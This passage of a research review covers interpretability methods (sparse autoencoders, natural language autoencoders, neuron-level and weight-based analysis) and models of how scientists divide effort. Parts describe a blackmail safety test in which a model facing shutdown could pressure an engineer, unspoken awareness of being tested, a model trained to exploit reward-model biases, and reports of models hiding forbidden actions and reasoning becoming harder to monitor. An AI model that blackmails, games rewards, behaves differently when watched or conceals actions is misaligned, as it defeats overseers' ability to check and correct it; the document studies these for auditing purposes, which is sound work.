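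The texts also contain errors. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA produced a false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. These errors usually fit the passage's theme. Claims about a passage's general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

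Deleting true claims from the verbalizer's text worsened the reconstructor's output more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Readers can check claims about the passage against the passage itself, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking, which auditors care about most. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could also make a plausible inference that the target model never made, whereas a probe or an SAE has much less capacity to add unsupported content.

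As with SAEs, an NLA's reconstruction score can be a poor guide to how well it performs. Within a training run, NLAs that reconstructed better also did better on five tests with known answers, such as working out a user's occupation, though the gains were sometimes small. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86%. Across models, however, the Opus 4.6 NLA explained less of the variance than the two NLAs for smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The researchers caution that the models differ too much for a fair comparison.

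*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, November 2026) proposed a way to avoid invented claims. Feng trains a language model to write example passages that activate a given direction as strongly as possible, instead of describing it. Anyone can check a passage by running it through the target model and measuring how strongly it activates the direction. On a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the passages matched unseen activations better than an NLA's texts did, and they activated 89% of the SAE latents Feng held out for testing. But the check shows only that a passage activates the direction, so someone still has to work out what the passages have in common, which NLAs were meant to make unnecessary.

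### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Anthropic mainly used NLAs to look for things a model represents but doesn't write down. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning contained no hint of suspicion, but the NLA's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

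To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model check the NLA's texts for references to a test. They counted a response as showing awareness of being tested if they found at least one such reference. By this measure, Anthropic found awareness in 16% of runs of a test about destructive actions during coding, although Claude never mentioned it in those runs. It also found awareness in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

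No one can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed as expected under different conditions. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to sound more realistic. The percentages themselves mean little, because checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise them. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it openly, because most of the sampled tokens came from other parts of a long response.

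This evidence supports using NLAs to measure awareness of testing, but it doesn't show that they were needed. Auditors who know they are looking for this awareness can train a linear probe for it or ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The researchers acknowledge both alternatives. They object that a model might answer dishonestly, or might work out the truth only when asked, but they don't report comparing NLAs with either method. SAEs had done worse in this sort of comparison in 2025.

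### The game again

The researchers did compare tools on the hidden-objective game, by giving an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different sets of tools to investigate the altered Haiku 3.5. This time, they trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that contained none of the invented Oxford documents.

Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read NLA texts that described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. SAEs did not reliably help in any of the set-ups. They had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias that connected the quirks.

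The result counts against SAEs on a task that suits them well, since the agent didn't know what it was looking for. But several features of the test favoured the NLA. The NLA began as a copy of the altered model, which had learned about the Oxford paper, so its weights contained the answer in some form. This advantage is legitimate, because a real auditor would also have the model. The researchers also trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and an NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models at all. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also revised the grading to give more weight to evidence from inside the model, though this should have helped SAEs too.

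Even with these advantages, the agents failed in more than five attempts out of six. When they could search the pretraining documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help. NLAs did improve the results when the agents had all the training data, including the later stages. In that case the agents mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be, and often overlooked the Oxford documents.

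NLAs are also limited by the amount of compute they need. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about five million tokens of explanation. Training an NLA for a single layer of Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLAs need too much compute to monitor every token while a large model trains, but that SAEs or linear probes might need little enough. They suggest using an NLA to propose an explanation and a more mechanistic method to check it. They had done this with the arithmetic problem, where the NLA's texts first suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and the attribution graph, built from sparse latents, supported this.

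### The December 2026 update

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. Previously, its main aim was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, and its main tools were SAEs and transcoders. The team now gives more weight to research it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what happens in a model at different levels of detail.

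Lindsey's first reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, developers need monitors that read activations directly.

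The second reason is that models have begun to cause serious problems. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has to find out why these things happened and explain them publicly, and the answer often depends on what the model represented when it acted. The team had already put considerable effort into these investigations, including one into an incident during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

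Some of the newer research had appeared over the summer, including *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Wes Gurnee, one of the two lead authors, had written the 2024 warning about SAE reconstruction errors. The paper argues that a model keeps a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. It introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding these representations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives one fixed linear map for each layer, which turns an activation into a list of words the model is ready to use.

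In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improvement to the lens in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions give very noisy tables that spoil the average, so they sorted the activations into clusters, computed a map for each cluster and learned how much weight to give each map. In practice, this mostly meant discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. The lens produces a short list that people can read, as an SAE does, but has no latents to train or name. It can only express what fits into single words or fragments of words.

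Anthropic continued to work on SAEs after its priorities changed. In June 2026, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a project by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson on "turn-averaged" SAEs, which introduces SAEs as "a valuable tool". On 23 November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) still listed SAEs and transcoders among the foundations of most interpretability tools, alongside probes, steering vectors, lenses and models that describe activations in words. The purpose did change, however. Anthropic's team had once improved its decompositions in the hope of explaining a model completely, but in the 2026 audits it used them to check a specific explanation of a specific mistake.

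Google DeepMind had made a similar move a year earlier, but for different reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew on the team's disappointment with SAEs. Lindsey instead pointed to changes in the models, which had become more capable and harder to monitor, and had done things that needed explaining. A team that believed SAEs had worked well could still accept this argument.

The two teams also differ over reading a model's written reasoning. The DeepMind team counts it among the simple methods to try first, while Anthropic's team is preparing for models on which it works less well. If Lindsey is right, one of the baselines for interpretability tools will become weaker, and methods that use activations will look better by comparison. But linear probes also use activations, so this wouldn't by itself favour SAEs.

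Both teams have kept some exploratory research. Anthropic's 2026 plan still includes basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, alongside its work on monitoring and investigations.

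## Methods that drew less effort: neurons and the decomposition of weights

By late 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were both using SAEs for narrower purposes than they had once planned. A few small teams had gone back to the model's own neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to replace. Others had switched from decomposing activations to decomposing weights, the fixed numbers that a model learns in training. SAEs may have drawn effort away from these approaches, or the approaches may not have been workable much earlier.

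### Why researchers left neurons

Doubts about neurons are older than SAEs. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from networks and found that "cat neurons", which respond to one recognisable thing, mattered no more to performance than confusing ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) nevertheless tried to explain the image classifier InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time. They could interpret many of the neurons but described polysemantic ones as a major challenge. *Zoom In* also named the two solutions researchers later tried, which were "unfolding" a network into purer features and training one without polysemantic neurons.

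Neurons looked less interpretable in language models. In 2023, before the first SAE papers, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure. That autumn, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Researchers tried interpreting neurons and dropped the approach because neurons did badly on the tests available at the time.

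### Cammarata's essay

Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's 2023 project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence against neurons. He calls the 26,000-word essay a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so gains if people believe networks are readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

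The essay begins with InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, adding later improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easily interpretable in the retrained model. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car that a larger network would divide among several. If small networks packed unrelated concepts together for lack of room, these versions should have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

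Cammarata also reinterprets the most famous examples. *Zoom In* described a circuit that seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons for later use. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. The neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

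His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron expands to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs had nothing in common.

The example also shows why the hypothesis is hard to test by reading passages. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a neuron for "iy" would come to fire on "do it yourself", and a determined reader can find some link between almost any two texts. Tracking the neuron during training gives better evidence, because it shows whether the second meaning developed from the first. Another check would be to mix passages from unrelated neurons and see how often judges still find a common theme.

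Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could still occur elsewhere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is often confused with polysemanticity, though neurons can be polysemantic without it. Superposition can also occur when no neuron is polysemantic. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, and each adds its own fixed direction to a residual stream of only 5,376 numbers, so those directions must overlap even if every neuron represents a single feature. Most of the SAEs and probes discussed so far read the residual stream, so their users would still have to deal with interference.

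### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Many current models compute a neuron's activation a from two readings of the input x:

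a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are learned directions, and SiLU is a smoother version of the ReLU. The neuron then adds a · w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. Suppose g · x is 3, so that SiLU(g · x) is about 2.9. If u · x is 2, the activation a is about 5.7, and if u · x is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron therefore adds a multiple of w in the first case and subtracts it in the second, and the two cases may occur in quite different texts.

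Cammarata therefore counts the two signs separately, which is reasonable but gives a higher percentage than counting whole neurons would. If the signs were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and the two jobs could still differ.

The percentage also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, so it appears to have several related jobs only if the weaker activations are included. Cammarata acknowledges this in a footnote and says that the percentage varies with the layer and with what people view as "one thing". In smaller samples that he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He had removed the headline percentage from a draft but restored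 it because early readers felt lost without one.

There are also two common ways to set the cut-off. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10. One researcher reads every passage where the activation exceeds 5, and another reads the top 3% of tokens, which might include activations as low as 1. They could reach different conclusions about the same neuron without either making a mistake.

This is why the 90% can't be compared directly with the 2023 scores. Bricken and colleagues deliberately included weak activations in their ratings, and they used a different scale and a single-layer model. Neurons may well be more readable in newer models, but the two sets of numbers don't show by how much.

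Other researchers were divided. *Media Monitor* reports that one called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it amounted to little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture, and wrote that researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata himself said some people had taken his claims too far, and that researchers still didn't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

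### The companion paper

Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It had five authors, including Cammarata and Tom McGrath, who had defended methods without labels in the discussion of Google DeepMind's results. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

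The team first tested whether weak activations matter. On each token, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. This is the best available answer to the complaint about weak activations, because it suggests that readers who ignore them miss little of what the model uses. The damage may still be larger than it looks, because loss falls slowly as developers add computing power. A model with 2.9% higher loss might match one trained with considerably less computing power.

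Next, the team looked at each neuron's role instead of the texts that activate it. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A Colorado neuron, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

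Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these guesses in place of the real values recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be recovered.
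- The agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least informative of these results, because even a description that is far too broad can be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. The 73% comes from a harder test, since a description that predicts activity in the wrong places restores less of the model's performance. But that figure covers only strong activations, for which the team had found neurons easiest to describe.

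All these results come from one open model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objected that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether such methods work on those laboratories' unpublished designs, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

### How many neurons a model needs

A more detailed reply followed on 28 November. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary models, those without experts:

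| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For the largest Gemma 3 model, this comes to about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers. An SAE typically describes a layer with tens or hundreds of latents, though it usually degrades the model's predictions more than this test allows. The result is compatible with the claim that each neuron has one main function, but it shows that a person who could interpret every neuron would still have a huge number to read for a single token.

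inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token and that Goodfire's team had left untouched. Counting it raises the share to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the active neurons compete for places in a single ranking.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent to them, and sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method had almost the same effect. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. The 90% estimate had not yet been tested either.

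### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and how it affects the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on texts about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, an obvious link that its automatic description doesn't mention.

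A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also compares neurons with simple baselines, which SAE researchers had been slow to do. It reports that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than linear probes. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in finetuned models. Like SAEs, neurons need no labels, and they also avoid the extra training that SAEs require.

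Single neurons may still be the wrong unit for some purposes. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* describes a user study in which people found the main principal components of an image classifier's activations easier to interpret than its main neurons. The classifier was AlexNet, from 2012, and Cammarata argues that later designs are cleaner. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that are active together. These groups steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than either SAEs or the difference between average activations, which had beaten SAEs in *AxBench*.

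### Could researchers have returned to neurons sooner?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, provide the best evidence on this. The four authors, at Transluce and Stanford, first released the work in November 2025. They asked how many units it takes to explain one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the right verb form in sentences such as "The parents are". To test a set of units C, they set all the others to their average values and measured how strongly the model still preferred "are" to "is":

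faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the preference with only those units left intact, m(M) is the preference of the whole model, and m(∅) is the preference when every unit is set to its average. If these are 3.8, 4 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.95.

Earlier comparisons of this kind had made SAEs look much better than neurons. Arora and colleagues traced the difference to which activations researchers had used and how they had estimated each unit's importance. Researchers had used the MLP's outputs, taken after its last matrix multiplication mixes all the neurons together, so there was little reason to expect any single output to mean something. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap closed when the team estimated importance with RelP, a newer, more accurate method that needed one backward pass through the model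 instead of ten. About 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and neurons were about as sparse as SAE latents.

The larger improvement came from a fairer baseline and required no new tool. Anyone comparing SAEs with neurons in 2024 could have made that change, but few people checked, probably because they believed neurons were hopeless. RelP, however, dates from 2025. Verb agreement is a narrow task, so 200 neurons can be enough for it, while a whole prediction needs tens or hundreds of thousands.

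Goodfire's study would have been harder to do earlier, because it used AI agents to design and run experiments on individual neurons. In 2023, GPT-4 could only read a few passages and propose an explanation. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 kept the model's size and data the same and used ordinary architectural improvements, so a laboratory could probably have retrained the model this way years earlier. But few people had reason to try once they believed that superposition caused polysemantic neurons and that ordinary architectural improvements wouldn't fix it.

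### Decomposing the weights

In January 2025, Apollo Research introduced a way to decompose a model's weights, in a paper with five authors. One of them, Lee Sharkey, had co-written the September 2023 SAE paper. An SAE describes what is active in a model on a given token, while weight decomposition tries to split the weights that produce that activity into parts. Sharkey and two colleagues published an improved version in June, and the work later continued at Goodfire.

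The improved method splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction v in its input and writes one direction u to its output. Suppose a matrix turns "France" into "Paris" and "Japan" into "Tokyo", and the directions for the two countries are at right angles. One piece can map "France" to "Paris" and another "Japan" to "Tokyo". Removing the Japan piece then doesn't change the matrix's output on a text about France.

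The decomposition is trained so that its pieces add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed on any one input. To check that the other pieces aren't needed, training shrinks them by random amounts and penalises any change in the model's output. This avoids a weakness of SAEs, whose latents may describe patterns in the text that the model never uses.

Researchers then have to group the pieces into larger mechanisms, and they are still working out how. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested ways of doing this on a small network with known mechanisms. Grouping pieces that matter on the same inputs worked better than comparing how the pieces affect the gradients of the output, which Mayner had expected to work best.

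Weight decomposition is limited mainly by the size of the models it can handle. The January 2025 method needed so much computing power and depended so heavily on its settings that Apollo's researchers used it only on toy models. The June version handled slightly larger models. The language model that Mayner treats as the standard test case has 67 million parameters, about as many as the smallest model in the September 2023 SAE paper.

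A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* was glad that Apollo had moved away from SAEs and thought its weight-based work deserved about three times as much recognition. More attention might have led researchers to apply it to larger models sooner. But Apollo's researchers designed the method partly in response to problems they had with SAEs, such as feature splitting, so some of the earlier SAE work contributed to it.

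### Training models with few connections

OpenAI researchers took the other route from *Zoom In* and trained models to be easier to read. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* was published in November 2025, and its first author, Leo Gao, had led the work on GPT-4's SAE. The team trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the most extreme case. This limits how many connections each neuron can have, whereas Anthropic's 2023 attempt limited how many neurons could be active.

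The models had so few connections that the team could follow some computations from start to finish. One such computation chooses the quotation mark that closes a Python string, which must match the one that opened it. In one model, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another records which kind it is. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. For simple tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss.

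These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered weights inefficiently. The team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. It also had only early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, so researchers cannot yet use the method to learn much about a model like Claude or GPT-4.

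Neuronpedia hosts OpenAI's circuits alongside other releases, mostly SAEs, including one from Goodfire. SAEs were ready to use for many existing models, but anyone who wanted to apply weight sparsity to a different problem had to train a new and much weaker model. This requirement would have discouraged people even if SAEs had never become popular.

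## Whether the concentration on one method helped or hurt exploration

In 2024, putting more interpretability researchers on neurons, weights or comparisons with linear probes would mostly have meant taking them off SAEs. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of choice with small mathematical models. We can use these models to identify which facts about the field determine whether the concentration on SAEs helped or hurt exploration, but not to work out what a different allocation of researchers would have produced.

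### Dividing a scientific community

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray pictures or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist the better chance. They all use X-rays, and they are "still working on the problem", because only guesswork could have solved it. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if some had used the method that looked worse. The case for dividing people between methods is stronger when there are many researchers, when a method needs only a few of them to get most of its benefit, and when the methods are similarly promising.

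An invented example shows how much a split can matter. Suppose there are 100 researchers and two methods, A and B, which succeed or fail independently. With n researchers on A and m on B, the chances of success are

P_A = 0.6 (1 − e^(−n/20))

P_B = 0.3 (1 − e^(−m/10))

and the chance that at least one method succeeds is 1 − (1 − P_A)(1 − P_B). A is twice as promising as B, but both curves flatten as people join.

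| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.596 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.593 | 0.190 | 0.670 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.582 | 0.285 | 0.701 |
| 67 | 33 | 0.579 | 0.289 | 0.701 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The best split is 70 to 30. Most of the gain comes from moving the first ten people off A. This lowers A's chance by only 0.003, because A already has more people than it can use well.

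Researchers who want credit might reach a good split without a planner, and in Kitcher's example selfish chemists do better than high-minded ones. If everyone working on a successful method shares the credit equally, then when all 100 are on A, each can expect 0.596/100, or about 0.006 of the credit. The first person to move to B would work on it alone and could expect 0.029, almost five times as much. People keep moving until nobody gains by switching, at 67 on A and 33 on B. Kitcher approximated the fraction on A at this point as A's maximum chance of success divided by the sum of the two methods' maximum chances, here 0.6/0.9.

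Michael Strevens extends this argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if a rival was only days behind. Strevens defends the rule as a way of spreading people across research programmes so that society gets as much benefit as possible.

These arguments depend on everyone being able to recognise a correct answer when a method delivers one, as Kitcher assumes. SAE research didn't meet this condition because nobody had a list of a language model's true features. Researchers instead gave credit for things that looked like success, such as a striking latent or a lower reconstruction error, and that can keep people on a method whether or not it works.

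*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) raises the related objection to Strevens that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, since someone who repeats a finding gets little or no credit. Adding a well-built probe to a published SAE experiment and rerunning it is much like a replication. A researcher who did this in early 2024 and found that the SAE outperformed the probe would have had little to publish. The opposite result was more rewarding, judging by the attention Google DeepMind's post received, but nobody could know in advance which result they would get.

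### Methods that need a team

Kitcher also considers methods that achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. If B's chance of success instead rises slowly at first, then quickly, and reaches its maximum of 0.3 at 30 people, Kitcher's formula for such a curve gives one person on B a chance of about 0.001. That is less than the 0.006 each person can expect on A, so nobody moves, although the community would still be better off with 30 people on B.

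If ten people move together, B's chance rises to 0.078, or about 0.008 each, and moving becomes worthwhile. Kitcher's remedy is therefore a laboratory director who can move a whole group. He thought some local autocracy could make a scientific community more flexible.

A few people in interpretability could redirect a whole team. When Google DeepMind's team turned away from basic SAE research, several experienced researchers changed direction together, with computing power and access to Gemini. A doctoral student who suspected in 2024 that weights were a better object of study than activations had no comparable option. Apollo Research had a team and did switch to studying weights, but its method was still limited to very small models, as one would expect if weight decomposition needs more people than Apollo had.

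The same curve can also justify concentrating on SAEs. A dozen scattered researchers could not have trained an SAE on GPT-4 or released *Gemma Scope*. If SAEs only become informative at that scale, dividing researchers evenly among five methods in 2023 might have left every project too small to show whether its method worked.

### Stubborn scientists and slow news

Some scientists stay with a method after the evidence has turned against it. Kitcher's example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents. Joseph Priestley held on to the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and he was wrong. Kitcher thinks both men served the scientific community well, because a few defenders give a theory every chance to succeed before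 others abandon it completely.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman turned this idea into a simulation. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains it with doctors who can prescribe an old drug, whose success rate they know, or a new one. Each doctor prescribes whichever seems better and learns from her own patients and those of the colleagues she talks to. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce data about it. If its first patients do badly by chance and every doctor hears of it, they may all go back to the old drug and never find out that the new one was better. If each doctor talks to only two others, the bad results spread more slowly. Some doctors keep prescribing the new drug, and their later results can persuade the others to try it again.

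Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and didn't take it up again until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that the idea was right.

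Something similar to the case of Palmer's stain may have happened with neurons. They looked much worse than SAEs until Arora and colleagues measured the right activations in 2025, using a better procedure that had been available all along.

In Zollman's simulations, stubborn beliefs protected a group in the same way as the slow spread of results. But groups that were both very stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Very stubborn scientists did best when everyone shared all their results.

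Rosenstock and colleagues then showed that limiting communication improves accuracy only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's original simulations, the old drug worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock's team kept ten doctors with 1,000 patients each per round but raised the new drug's success rate. At 51%, doctors who each talked to two neighbours reached the right answer less than two percentage points more often than doctors who all talked to one another. At 52.5%, there was no difference. The advantage also shrank with more doctors or more data per doctor in each round. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected group got the right answer 99.12% of the time and the other group 100%, but the fully connected group needed 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977.

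Restricting communication helps only when a small group with little data is comparing two nearly equal options. For that situation, Rosenstock and colleagues instead recommend two remedies that don't require anyone to ignore good data: people who keep investigating both options, and stricter standards for how much evidence a conclusion needs.

The simulation result makes it unlikely that SAE researchers went wrong by talking to one another too much. The probe clearly outperformed the SAE once Google DeepMind's team compared them on harmful requests. In the simulations, every doctor who prescribes a drug finds out whether patients recover. But SAE researchers in 2024 mostly measured how well the SAE copied an activation, and sharing that number more or less widely wouldn't have shown how SAEs compared with probes.

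In the models, commitment to one method can also help or hurt, and a champion does the most good while few people follow. In the invented example, ten people who refuse to leave B raise the chance of success from 0.596 to 0.670, about 70% of the best possible gain, even though B is the worse method. The chance falls to 0.300 if everyone follows a champion of B, and if everyone follows a champion of A, the community returns to the situation in the first row of the table.

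By this reasoning, the same commitment to SAEs could have helped exploration in early 2023, when hardly anyone was working on them, and hurt it a year later. Cammarata's defence of neurons is useful for the same reason, even if his figure of 90% turns out to be far too high.

### The case that concentration sped up discovery

Eighteen months passed between the first of the two 2023 papers and Google DeepMind's negative results. In the first eight or nine months, researchers went from training SAEs on a one-layer language model to training them on GPT-4. That is fast for a method whose main promise, a readable list of everything a model represents, was ambitious and hard to test. The field got the negative results early enough to turn to other methods.

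Shared tools helped exploration a great deal. Researchers used *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's collection of trained SAEs, to show the method's limits in tests on harmful requests, on 113 probing datasets and on steering in *AxBench*, and in the larger version of the unlearning work. Google DeepMind probably would not have funded the collection if only a dozen people had been interested in SAEs.

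The SAE boom also trained people who went on to work on other methods. Kantamneni later helped lead Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, Gurnee worked on the Jacobian lens, and Sharkey moved to weight decomposition. Researchers who had never trained an SAE would have been less likely to know which of its faults a new method had to avoid.

But the speed of the whole programme is weak evidence of how quickly the test that mattered could have been run. A few people with a crude SAE and a good probe could probably have produced an early version of the negative result while everyone else went on scaling SAEs. In the invented example, that corresponds to taking a few researchers off A, where they add very little.

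The training argument is also not entirely one-sided. Roger and Greenblatt proposed something like a natural language autoencoder in 2023, before most researchers had heard of SAEs, so the idea didn't depend on the SAE boom. The three-year delay in developing it may have been due to researchers' focus on SAEs, and also to the lack of language models that could write sensible guesses about another model's activations.

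### The case that it crowded out alternatives

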